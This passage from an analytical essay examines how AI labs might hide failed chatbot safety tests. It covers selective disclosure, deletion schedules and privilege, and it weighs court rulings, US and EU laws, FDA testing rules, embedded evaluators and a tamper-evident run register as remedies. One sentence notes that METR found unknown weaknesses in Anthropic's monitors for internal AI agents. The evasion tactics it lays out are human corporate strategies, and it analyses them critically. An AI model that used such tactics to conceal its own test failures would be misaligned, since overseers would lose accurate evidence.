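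A simplified version shows how this can help the regulator. Suppose 100 chatbots are on sale, 80 safe and 20 unsafe, and nobody knows which. A further test would prove that 64 of the safe ones are safe and 10 of the unsafe ones are unsafe. The other 26, of which 16 are safe, would get unclear results. The regulator leaves a chatbot on sale only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be safe, whereas the labs would accept 30 percent.

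Without the test, every chatbot is 80 percent likely to be safe, so the regulator leaves all of them on sale. With public testing, it would withdraw the 26 with unclear results, because they are only 62 percent likely to be safe. The labs would lose 16 safe products, which matters more to them than removing 20 unsafe ones. They therefore don't run the test, and all 20 unsafe chatbots stay on sale.

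If the labs can test in private, they run the test and disclose the 10 chatbots it proves dangerous, because even they want to withdraw those, and stay silent about the rest. The regulator can work out that 80 of the remaining 90 are safe, which meets its standard. This halves the number of unsafe chatbots on sale, and both the labs and the regulator prefer this result.

The conclusion reverses if labs are more cautious. Labs that wanted at least a 50 percent chance of safety would test even if testing were public, and the regulator could then withdraw all 20 unsafe chatbots, along with the 16 safe ones that had unclear results. Private testing would leave 10 unsafe chatbots on sale, which the regulator considers worse.

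Herresthal also considers a regulator that has some chance of seeing the private results. Where companies would refuse to test in public, the regulator does best with the highest chance at which they will still test. In the example with the less cautious labs, that chance is about 37 percent. Lawsuits are somewhat similar, because discovery exposes some private tests and misses others. But a lab can also have to pay damages in a lawsuit, so a lower chance of exposure might deter it from testing.

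Several of the model's assumptions favour private testing. Tests cost nothing, the regulator knows how long the company could have tested, and the company cares enough about safety to withdraw a product it knows is unsafe. If the company wanted to keep the product on sale regardless, private testing would help neither side. The model also has no injured users who might sue, and the company in it cannot disclose only its favourable results, which is what the lab did when it published "16 of 16".

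Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of choice in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, an experiment in which a sender picked verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The results confirmed the main qualitative predictions of the theory the experiment tested.

A lab can select its evidence without deleting anything. Suppose a model fails one run in five and the lab runs 50 batches of 16. The chance that at least one batch contains no failures is about 76 percent. The lab could publish that batch alone and keep every log. This might well break the law on misleading consumers, but it would not violate Rule 37(e), and the adverse inference would not prevent it.

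### A short retention schedule

A lab could also delete all its logs after 30 days. If it tested a chatbot six weeks before release, the logs would be gone before the public had used it. The rulings on Google's deletion of its employees' chat messages show how courts view such a schedule once litigation begins.

According to a motion by the Justice Department, Google set many chats to "history off" by default, including every chat between two people. It permanently deleted these chats after 24 hours. If an employee turned history on, Google generally kept the messages for 30 days to 18 months.

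The first ruling came in a group of cases that consumers, states and developers brought over Google's app store, the Play Store. In April 2021 the plaintiffs asked why Google had handed over so few chats (eDiscovery Today, *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation*, 2023). Google had let employees whose messages might matter to the lawsuit choose whether to turn on chat history and, according to the law firm Sidley, failed to monitor what they did.

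Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the loss had not harmed the plaintiffs, because they already had a huge number of contracts, e-mails and strategy documents. Edelman quotes both arguments in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*.

In March 2023 Judge Donato of the Northern District of California rejected them. He accepted that Google could give its chat service "any retention period of its choosing", as Courthouse News reports, but held that it "fell strikingly short" of its duties after the lawsuits arrived. He found that Google intended to deprive the plaintiffs of the chats, according to MLex's *Google sanctioned in US Play Store antitrust litigation* (2023). He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' costs of pursuing the issue and postponed deciding on further sanctions.

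At the trial of game developer Epic Games' claim, the judge told jurors that they could infer that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google, but did not have to. They found for Epic in December 2023. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025, and that October the Supreme Court refused to suspend the resulting order requiring Google to open its app store to more competition. The jury had plenty of other evidence, so nobody can tell how much the missing chats contributed to the verdict.

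The second case concerned Google's search engine, and Judge Mehta was deciding it without a jury in the District of Columbia. In its *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement*, the Justice Department asked him to presume from the same deletion practice that the chats were unfavourable to Google, that its business justifications were pretexts and that it had intended to maintain its monopoly.

In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had broken antitrust law, but imposed no sanctions for the chats. BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024) notes that he covered the chats in three pages at the end of a 286-page decision. He did not need to rule on Google's handling of evidence to decide the case. But he was "taken aback" by the company's efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail, and wrote that it had trained employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", as The Star reports in *In landmark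 Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024). Google denied mishandling evidence.

In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026. Judge Leonie Brinkema of the Eastern District of Virginia took a similar approach to the chats in a case about online advertising. In April 2025 she wrote that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she did not need an adverse inference because the other evidence already proved the main claims.

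The two judges imposed no sanctions, but they did not approve of the deletions. The plaintiffs had enough other evidence to win, so the inference would have changed little. A family whose case depends on four missing transcripts would need the inference much more, but would probably have far less evidence of the lab's intent than the government had of Google's intent.

Google ended its daily deletion of the relevant chats in February 2023. The dispute continued in a separate case brought by Texas and other states, which asked for spoliation sanctions in January 2025. According to Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, the states argue that the policy itself was improper and cite a 2008 internal Google memo. They allege that Google told employees to chat with history off because it would not preserve those chats for future lawsuits. This allegation resembles the evidence against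 Rambus, whose retention policy was part of its litigation plans.

A new lab with no history of complaints could therefore adopt a 30-day deletion schedule fairly safely, as long as it had ordinary business reasons and treated passes and failures alike. It would have to suspend the schedule once it could reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and it could not safely leave that decision to its engineers, the way Google left it to its employees.

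An even-handed schedule also deletes evidence that would help the lab. If the lab deletes all 20 logs, it cannot use the 16 passes in its defence or prove that the score in its published report was accurate.

### Putting lawyers in charge

Mehta also criticised a Google programme called "communicate with care", in which, according to The Star, employees added lawyers to messages and marked the messages as privileged. The label does not make a message privileged unless the employee is really asking for or receiving legal advice, and copying a lawyer into a message about 4 failures does not make the failures secret.

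A lab could go further and have its lawyers commission the test. If the lawyers need the results to advise on a particular legal risk, the lab has a reasonable argument for keeping them confidential. The argument is much weaker for a test the lab would have run anyway. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a security company's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had directed the investigation. The bank had already hired the company to do this kind of work, and the court thought the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. A lab that tests every model before release would face the same objection.

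Lawyers can also claim work-product protection for material prepared in anticipation of litigation. But a lab that says it expected a lawsuit when it ran a test can hardly deny that it had a duty to preserve the results. Claiming the protection may keep the test transcripts from the plaintiff, but it makes deleting them much riskier.

The lab would also find privileged results hard to use, because if it told a jury or the public that the model had passed the lawyers' test, it would risk having to disclose the rest of the privileged results. To avoid this, it could first test the model privately under its lawyers' direction and repeat the test openly only if the model did well. A plaintiff might never learn of the first test, though a judge could order the lab to list the documents it was withholding.

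Meta's research on children shows how this can work in practice. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that the company had suppressed research on the safety of children using its virtual reality products. They said Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block sensitive studies after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research in 2021. According to documents the employees provided, the lawyers suggested describing findings in vaguer terms and involving counsel in sensitive research so that privilege would protect it.

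One of them, Jason Sattizahn, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his superiors ordered the deletion of the recording and notes of this statement. Meta rejected the overall account as a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. If that law applied to the interview, Meta had a lawful reason to delete the material, but a future plaintiff would still be unable to use it as evidence.

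The next month, a court ruled in a related case, in which the District of Columbia is suing Meta for allegedly misleading the public about the harm that Facebook and Instagram do to teenagers. Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove parts of their work on teenagers to limit the company's liability. She held that the crime-fraud exception applied, so Meta could not use privilege to withhold the communications in question. Meta replied that these were routine and appropriate conversations with lawyers, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

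The same exception failed against OpenAI partly because its alleged crime was already over when the lawyers gave their advice. The District, however, accuses Meta of continuing to mislead the public, so advice to hold back research could have helped Meta do that. A plaintiff could make a similar argument if a lab's lawyers told engineers to leave 4 failures out of a report that then claimed "16 of 16". Advice to run fewer tests would be harder to challenge if the lab made no misleading public statement.

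### Why a lab might keep its failures

All four options have a practical drawback because failed runs are often the most useful ones. An engineer learns little from a pass about what to change. The 4 failed transcripts might show that the model missed an indirect reference to suicide, or that it answered safely at first and gave in when the user insisted. The engineer can then change the model and send it the same messages again.

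Records of failures also help a lab compare models. If an old model failed 4 of 20 runs and its replacement failed 1, the lab needs to know whether the new model is better or was just graded more leniently. If it has kept the old transcripts, it can grade both sets by the same standard.

A lab may also need its unfavourable records to persuade other people that its system is safe. Stelling and colleagues describe safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. A lab might argue that its safeguards prevent harm even though the model is capable of causing it. It would then need to show which attacks succeeded, what it changed in response and whether those attacks still work. An assessor who sees only the tests that the safeguards passed has good reason to doubt that the lab looked hard enough for failures.

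These needs give labs a stronger everyday reason to keep records of failures than the remote threat of an adverse inference does. But they may end before a plaintiff needs the records. An engineer may finish with a transcript in a few weeks, while the lawsuit in the example begins 14 months after release. The lab could also keep the test messages to test future models and delete the old replies, which would satisfy most engineers but leave the family without the evidence it needs.

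A lab's departments may also disagree about which records to keep. The safety team may want to keep everything, the privacy team may want to delete conversations based on real users, and the lawyers may prefer fewer records of any kind. The retention period may then depend on who controls the storage settings.

The public knows little about how labs handle their evaluation records. OpenAI and other companies publish general rules for how long they keep customers' conversations, but no large lab appears to publish a retention schedule for its internal evaluation logs. Anthropic's search for break-ins in its evaluation runs shows that it kept records of many runs, but not whether it kept all of them or for how long. Outsiders also cannot tell whether labs keep failing results as long as passing ones, or how many safety tests the labs' lawyers direct.

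## Other rules that could stop selective deletion

Outsiders know so little about these practices partly because Rule 37(e) does not require anyone to keep records until a lawsuit is foreseeable. Even then, the adverse inference depends on the lab's motive. Other rules require less proof of motive, apply earlier, or make companies keep records whether or not anyone sues.

### State courts

Rule 37(e) binds only federal courts, and several of the suits over chatbots and suicide are in California's state courts. They may well stay there, because most large US labs have their headquarters in California. When the two sides come from different states or countries, the defendant can often move the case to a federal court, but generally not if the plaintiff sued in the defendant's home state.

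California's Evidence Code, in force since 1967, lets the factfinder consider a party's "willful suppression of evidence" when deciding what to infer from the rest of the case. Under the state's standard jury instruction, jurors who decide that a party intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence may conclude that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. The judge should give this instruction only if there is some evidence of intentional concealment or destruction. The rule applies to any party and any kind of evidence.

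This wording does not expressly require that the party meant to keep the evidence from an opponent in court. An employee who deleted 4 failed runs to get a model through an internal review has arguably suppressed evidence under California's rule, but may lack the intent to deprive that a federal court requires. The lab would reply that it could not have suppressed evidence for a lawsuit it had never thought about, and a judge might agree.

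California judges can also punish misuse of discovery with sanctions ranging from a fine to ending the case. A safe harbour protects a party whose systems lose electronic information through routine, good-faith operation. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a school district's system recorded over a video of an incident involving a student. A state appeal court held that the safe harbour does not protect a party that already had a duty to preserve the evidence, and that this duty begins when a lawsuit is probable, not merely possible. A lab that deletes its logs before release is therefore about as safe in California's courts as in federal ones.

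Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over the running of companies and has no juries, also penalises recklessness. Since 2019, its version of Rule 37(e) has allowed it to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it if that party acted recklessly, even without intending to deprive the other side of it. The court may also dismiss the case or enter a default judgment. The Montana officials who lost the surveillance footage might well have faced the presumption under this rule, since the trial judge called them reckless.

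In 2025 the court sanctioned Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer, in a shareholders' suit over the company's handling of users' data. She had selectively deleted e-mails from a personal account, and the judge thought the most revealing ones were probably gone. He required her to prove her defences by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual preponderance of the evidence. A penalty like this could hurt a lab that wants to prove it tested its model properly, because the lab would have to meet the higher standard without the logs it had deleted.

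A bereaved family could not normally sue in this court, but shareholders could sue the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic there for ignoring signs of danger, because both are Delaware companies. The drawback of a recklessness standard is that companies may keep far more records than anyone needs because they fear that a court will judge them in hindsight. The drafters of the federal rule complained about the same problem.

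### The EU's presumption of defect

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It counts software as a product. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

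The claimant does not have to prove why the manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence. CMS, a law firm, calls the presumption that the product was defective a departure from current law. It is more specific than an adverse inference, because it establishes one of the three things a claimant must prove, unless the manufacturer rebuts it with other evidence. The claimant still has to prove the harm and, usually, that the defect caused it.

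The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A chatbot released earlier stays under the old law unless the company substantially modifies it later. Each member state must write the directive into its own law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published draft bills. A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait until that country passes its own law.

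The directive has a serious weakness against selective deletion, because the duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a lab that deleted its 4 failed logs two years earlier no longer has them. The directive does not state whether the presumption applies to evidence that the defendant has destroyed. A court could decide that a company should not benefit from its own deletion, but the lab could argue that it has disclosed everything it has. If the court accepted that argument, a lab would have to disclose any failed logs it had kept, but could avoid this by deleting them early enough.

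National law may fill the gap, though not always with a lower standard of proof. Under Section 444 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, if a party destroys a document to deprive its opponent of it, the court may accept the opponent's account of what the document contained. Rule 37(e)(2) requires almost exactly the same motive. German courts have extended the principle to other evidence and to negligence, and may ease or reverse the burden of proof. But the party must have been at fault both in destroying the item and in failing to realise that it could matter as evidence, so a lab could again argue that nobody foresaw a lawsuit. In France, judges may draw conclusions from a party's refusal to cooperate with an inquiry. This rule is better suited to a log that a lab is withholding than to one it deleted long ago.

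The directive also requires a court to presume a defect, or the causal link, if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The main example given of such difficulty is technical complexity, but a judge could perhaps count missing test logs as well. A family with the user's conversation history and a surviving message about "four failures" might succeed this way without proving anything about the deletion.

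The main burden these rules place on manufacturers is disclosure. CMS expects some to respond with massive quantities of documents, which could make the 4 logs hard to find among millions of others. The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and judges must take trade secrets into account, but a lab may still worry about showing its test methods to a claimant's experts.

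### Record-keeping laws for AI labs

A law requiring labs to keep their evaluation logs would remove most of these arguments about motive and foresight. New York came close to passing one. The original version of its RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results they used to assess a model, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure. They would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

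The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original text, including this duty, and replaced it with text much closer to California's law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) describe this as the final version in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers now have to keep only the information they redact from their published safety documents.

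Even the original duty had gaps. It covered results "used in any assessment", so a lab could have argued that it had not used four runs it considered invalid. Outsiders need a test's settings and messages to replicate it, but not the transcripts of the model's replies.

Like the New York law, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their main fines apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, covers companies that sign it. Most of the large labs have signed, but Meta refused.

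| Law or code | In force | What the developer must keep | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Information redacted from published documents, for 5 years | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same, plus the outside auditor's report for as long as the model is in use and 5 years afterwards | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
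| EU code of practice | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Model documentation for 10 years after release, and data on serious incidents for at least 5 years | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws would do little about the 20 runs. A lab that publishes "16 of 16" and redacts nothing has no redacted information to keep. None of the three laws lists failure to keep records as a violation that can be fined. A lab could be fined for deleting its logs if it had promised in its safety framework to keep them, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as violating a framework in California.

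The laws also concentrate on catastrophic risk, which they define as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A test of how a chatbot answers one suicidal user falls outside this definition. If the lab had tested for help with biological weapons, reporting "16 of 16" might break all three states' rules against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general would still need evidence of the 4 failures to prove a violation, and nobody else can sue for one.

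Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which California and New York do not, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the lab may not make payment depend on the result. But the lab may forbid the auditor to copy or remove anything. The audit also covers compliance with the law rather than the accuracy of every test, and the lab may have deleted the four logs well before the auditor arrives. An auditor who asks for a list of runs might still notice that four run numbers are missing.

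The EU code requires more detail. Companies must prepare a description of their model evaluations and results, which the EU's AI Office can request. Their report on each model must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a lab drew five samples at random from all 20 runs, it would have about a 72 percent chance of including at least one of the 4 failures. If it deleted the failures first, the chance would be zero, although the lab could be fined for misleading the regulator if its report concealed them. The code is mainly about large-scale risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it may not cover the suicide test.

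Legislators could write a stricter duty, but they would have to decide when it begins. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that if a reporting duty applies only when a company assesses a risk, with no minimum legal standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. A duty to keep test logs would create the same incentive. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements, strong confidentiality rules, and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports so that they aren't punished for finding a problem. Combined, anonymous reports would help a regulator, but not a family that needs a particular transcript.

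Keeping every record also creates risks. Transcripts of successful attacks show how to get around a model's safeguards, so a store of them is worth stealing. Logs based on real users' conversations may contain intimate details, and EU data-protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A narrower duty might cover the settings, scores and transcripts of tests that a lab relies on when it releases a model, with names and other identifying details removed. Engineers could then delete the results of casual experiments, though a lab might call a test casual after seeing unwelcome results.

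### Criminal law

The threat of prison may deter an engineer from deleting logs more than the risk that a jury will later draw an inference against the lab. Section 1519 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly destroy a record in order to obstruct or influence a federal investigation, or any other matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. It applies to individuals as well as companies and carries a sentence of up to 20 years. Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron.

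Section 1519 also covers destroying records in "contemplation" of an investigation, so the investigation need not exist yet. In 2008 David Kernell, a student, broke into the e-mail account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for vice-president. After writing online that he feared the FBI, he deleted files from his computer before the authorities contacted him. The Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction under section 1519 in 2012. A lab that deletes failed runs before release could therefore commit this crime even if it does not yet owe any future plaintiff a duty to preserve records.

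But a private lawsuit is not a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, so an engineer who deletes the 4 logs only to hide them from a bereaved family does not violate section 1519. Deleting them to hide them from a regulator might violate it. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. An employee of one of those companies would take a serious legal risk by deleting a failed test of conversations with suicidal teenagers.

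Prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in a civil case. They also have to learn about the deletion and decide that it is worth prosecuting. The severity of the penalty may partly make up for these obstacles, since a very small chance of prison could frighten an engineer more than a much larger chance that the company will pay damages.

Halliburton's conviction after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows how lenient the outcome can be for a company. Halliburton had cemented the well for BP and had recommended 21 centralisers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the hole. BP used 6. After the explosion, Halliburton ran computer simulations comparing 6 centralisers with 21 and found little difference, which weakened any attempt to blame BP's choice. Staff deleted these results, and those of later simulations, on instructions from within the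 company. Forensic experts could not recover the originals.

These were unwelcome test runs, much like the 4 failed ones. In 2013 Halliburton pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, not to a violation of section 1519, and paid the maximum fine of $200,000. It also voluntarily paid $55 million to a wildlife foundation. The fine alone would hardly deter a large lab, since deleting the logs in the $10 million example saves $4 million if it succeeds.

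Engineers delete files every day, and if a broader criminal law made them fear prosecution for innocent deletions, they might keep everything or avoid safety work. The intent requirement protects them, but it also makes it difficult to prosecute someone for quietly changing a storage setting.

### How drug makers must treat a failed test

US rules already bar drug manufacturers from discarding bad results. The Food and Drug Administration's manufacturing regulations, in force since 1979, require laboratory records to include complete data from all the tests needed to show that a drug meets its standards. The company must investigate any unexplained failure and record its findings. It must keep the records for at least a year after the batch's expiry date, and inspectors can read them.

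The law treats a drug made in breach of these rules as adulterated, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. The government can seize the drug or ask a court to stop production without proving that the company meant to hide anything, and selling the drug is a crime even without intent. Enforcement therefore doesn't depend on a patient suffering harm, finding a lawyer and discovering that a record is missing.

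In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), Judge Wolin of the federal court in New Jersey had to decide when the rules allow a laboratory to set a bad result aside. The government accused Barr, a maker of generic drugs, of retesting failed batches until they passed, which companies call "testing into compliance", and of dismissing failures without proper investigation.

The judge rejected the strict view that one failing result always disqualifies a batch, because an analyst may have made a mistake. But the company must investigate before it blames a result on laboratory error, and it must document its reasons. It may retest as part of a proper investigation, but it may not keep retesting until it gets the result it wants. It also may not hide a failing result by averaging it with passing ones. The judge granted the government some of the restrictions it had asked for.

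Under similar rules, the chatbot lab would have to keep all 20 runs and investigate the 4 failures. If the software had cut a reply off halfway, the lab could exclude that run from the score, but it would have to keep the partial reply and explain the decision. If the model had encouraged the user, the failure would count. The rules would also bar the lab from repeating the test 50 times and publishing only the best batch, which neither Rule 37(e) nor a simple retention duty would prevent.

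The comparison with drug testing has limits. A drug has a written specification, such as how much of the active ingredient a tablet must contain, before anyone tests a batch. No regulator has decided how often a chatbot may answer a suicidal user badly, so a lab could keep records of all its failures and still declare the model safe. The drug rules also focus on tests used to approve a product for sale, whereas an AI lab's most revealing results may come from informal experiments.

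These rules also need inspectors, and even then some companies cheat. Able Laboratories, another generic drug maker in New Jersey, recalled its entire range in 2005 after the discovery that its staff had manipulated failing test results, and it soon went bankrupt. Bankruptcy is a far greater penalty than an adverse inference in one lawsuit, but regulators could impose something similar on AI labs only if they had the staff to examine the labs' records and the power to stop a release. Small developers might struggle to afford the paperwork.

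### Records outside the lab's control

A lab cannot quietly delete a record that somebody else holds, but most external evaluators test models through an outside interface and never see the lab's earlier runs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to a lab's systems, staff and documents as its own employees have. The evaluators could examine assessment results and agent logs, and ask engineers about gaps.

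Two small assessments of this kind have taken place. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of both labs have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

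The same access could help to uncover deleted tests, although neither assessment was about them. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded evaluators to have more context than outside testers and to investigate surprises more easily. An evaluator who was checking one score and noticed four missing run numbers could search the lab's own systems for the transcripts, if the lab had not yet deleted every copy.

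Evaluators who see a record may not be able to keep a copy, because labs may supervise them and limit what they take off site to protect intellectual property. Charnock and colleagues accept such restrictions. An evaluator who had read all 20 transcripts could testify about them, but the family would have to rely on that person's memory and notes. The proposed detailed quarterly public reports would help, especially as the evaluators would keep editorial control and the lab could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. But the proposed assessments concentrate on how labs use AI internally, so they might never cover the suicide test.

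Labs have other reasons to hesitate to host embedded evaluators, who take up staff time, may see trade secrets by accident, and could uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits. A plaintiff might also demand the evaluators' notes. The notes are useful for preserving evidence, but the risk of such a demand gives the lab a reason to show the evaluators less. The lab and the evaluators could agree in advance on how to handle these demands, but a private contract would not normally override a court order.

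Employees can also report a deletion. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's final law has none, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

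An engineer who reported the deletion of the 4 logs might not qualify, because the suicide test does not concern a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. California's older whistleblower law is broader and protects employees who reasonably believe their employer has broken the law. But deleting logs before any duty to preserve them begins may be legal. An employee also has to notice the deletion, and even one with full protection may not want to risk a career over 4 transcripts.

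A tamper-evident run register would rely less on anyone's courage. It would work as follows:

- Before each run starts, the software automatically adds a numbered entry with the time, the model version and the test settings.
- When the run ends, the software adds a hash of the transcript, a short code calculated from the text. Any change to the text would produce a different code.
- Each entry also includes a hash of the entry before it, so nobody can remove or alter an entry without breaking the chain.
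- The lab regularly sends the latest hash to an outside body, which prevents it from rebuilding the whole chain later.

If the lab deleted the logs of the 4 failed runs, the register would still show that it had started 20. Unlike the man in the Yonkers taser case, the plaintiff would not have to guess whether the missing transcripts ever existed. Readers who saw "16 of 16" could also ask about the other 4 runs, if the lab published the total or let an auditor see it. The lab has to register each run before starting it, because a lab that registers only finished tests can leave out those with unfavourable results.

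The register would need little storage and would be fairly private. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed would take about 4.5 megabytes. A hash does not reveal the transcript, especially if the software mixes in random data to stop anyone from testing guesses. The lab could therefore delete a real user's conversation to protect their privacy and still leave proof that the record had existed. The test settings are more sensitive, since competitors might learn from them what the lab is working on, but the outside body needs only the hashes.

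The register would not preserve what the model said to the imaginary user, or show why the lab deleted it. If a plaintiff has a 70 percent chance at each of the three steps to an adverse inference, a register that made discovery certain would raise the overall chance from 34 to 49 percent. That is still well below the 80 percent needed to deter the lab in the original example. The register would work better alongside a duty to keep the transcripts, because a missing transcript would then be a violation whatever the motive.

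A lab could also run a sensitive test on a machine not connected to the register. An auditor could compare the register with the lab's bills for computing time, but a test of 20 short conversations would cost too little to stand out.
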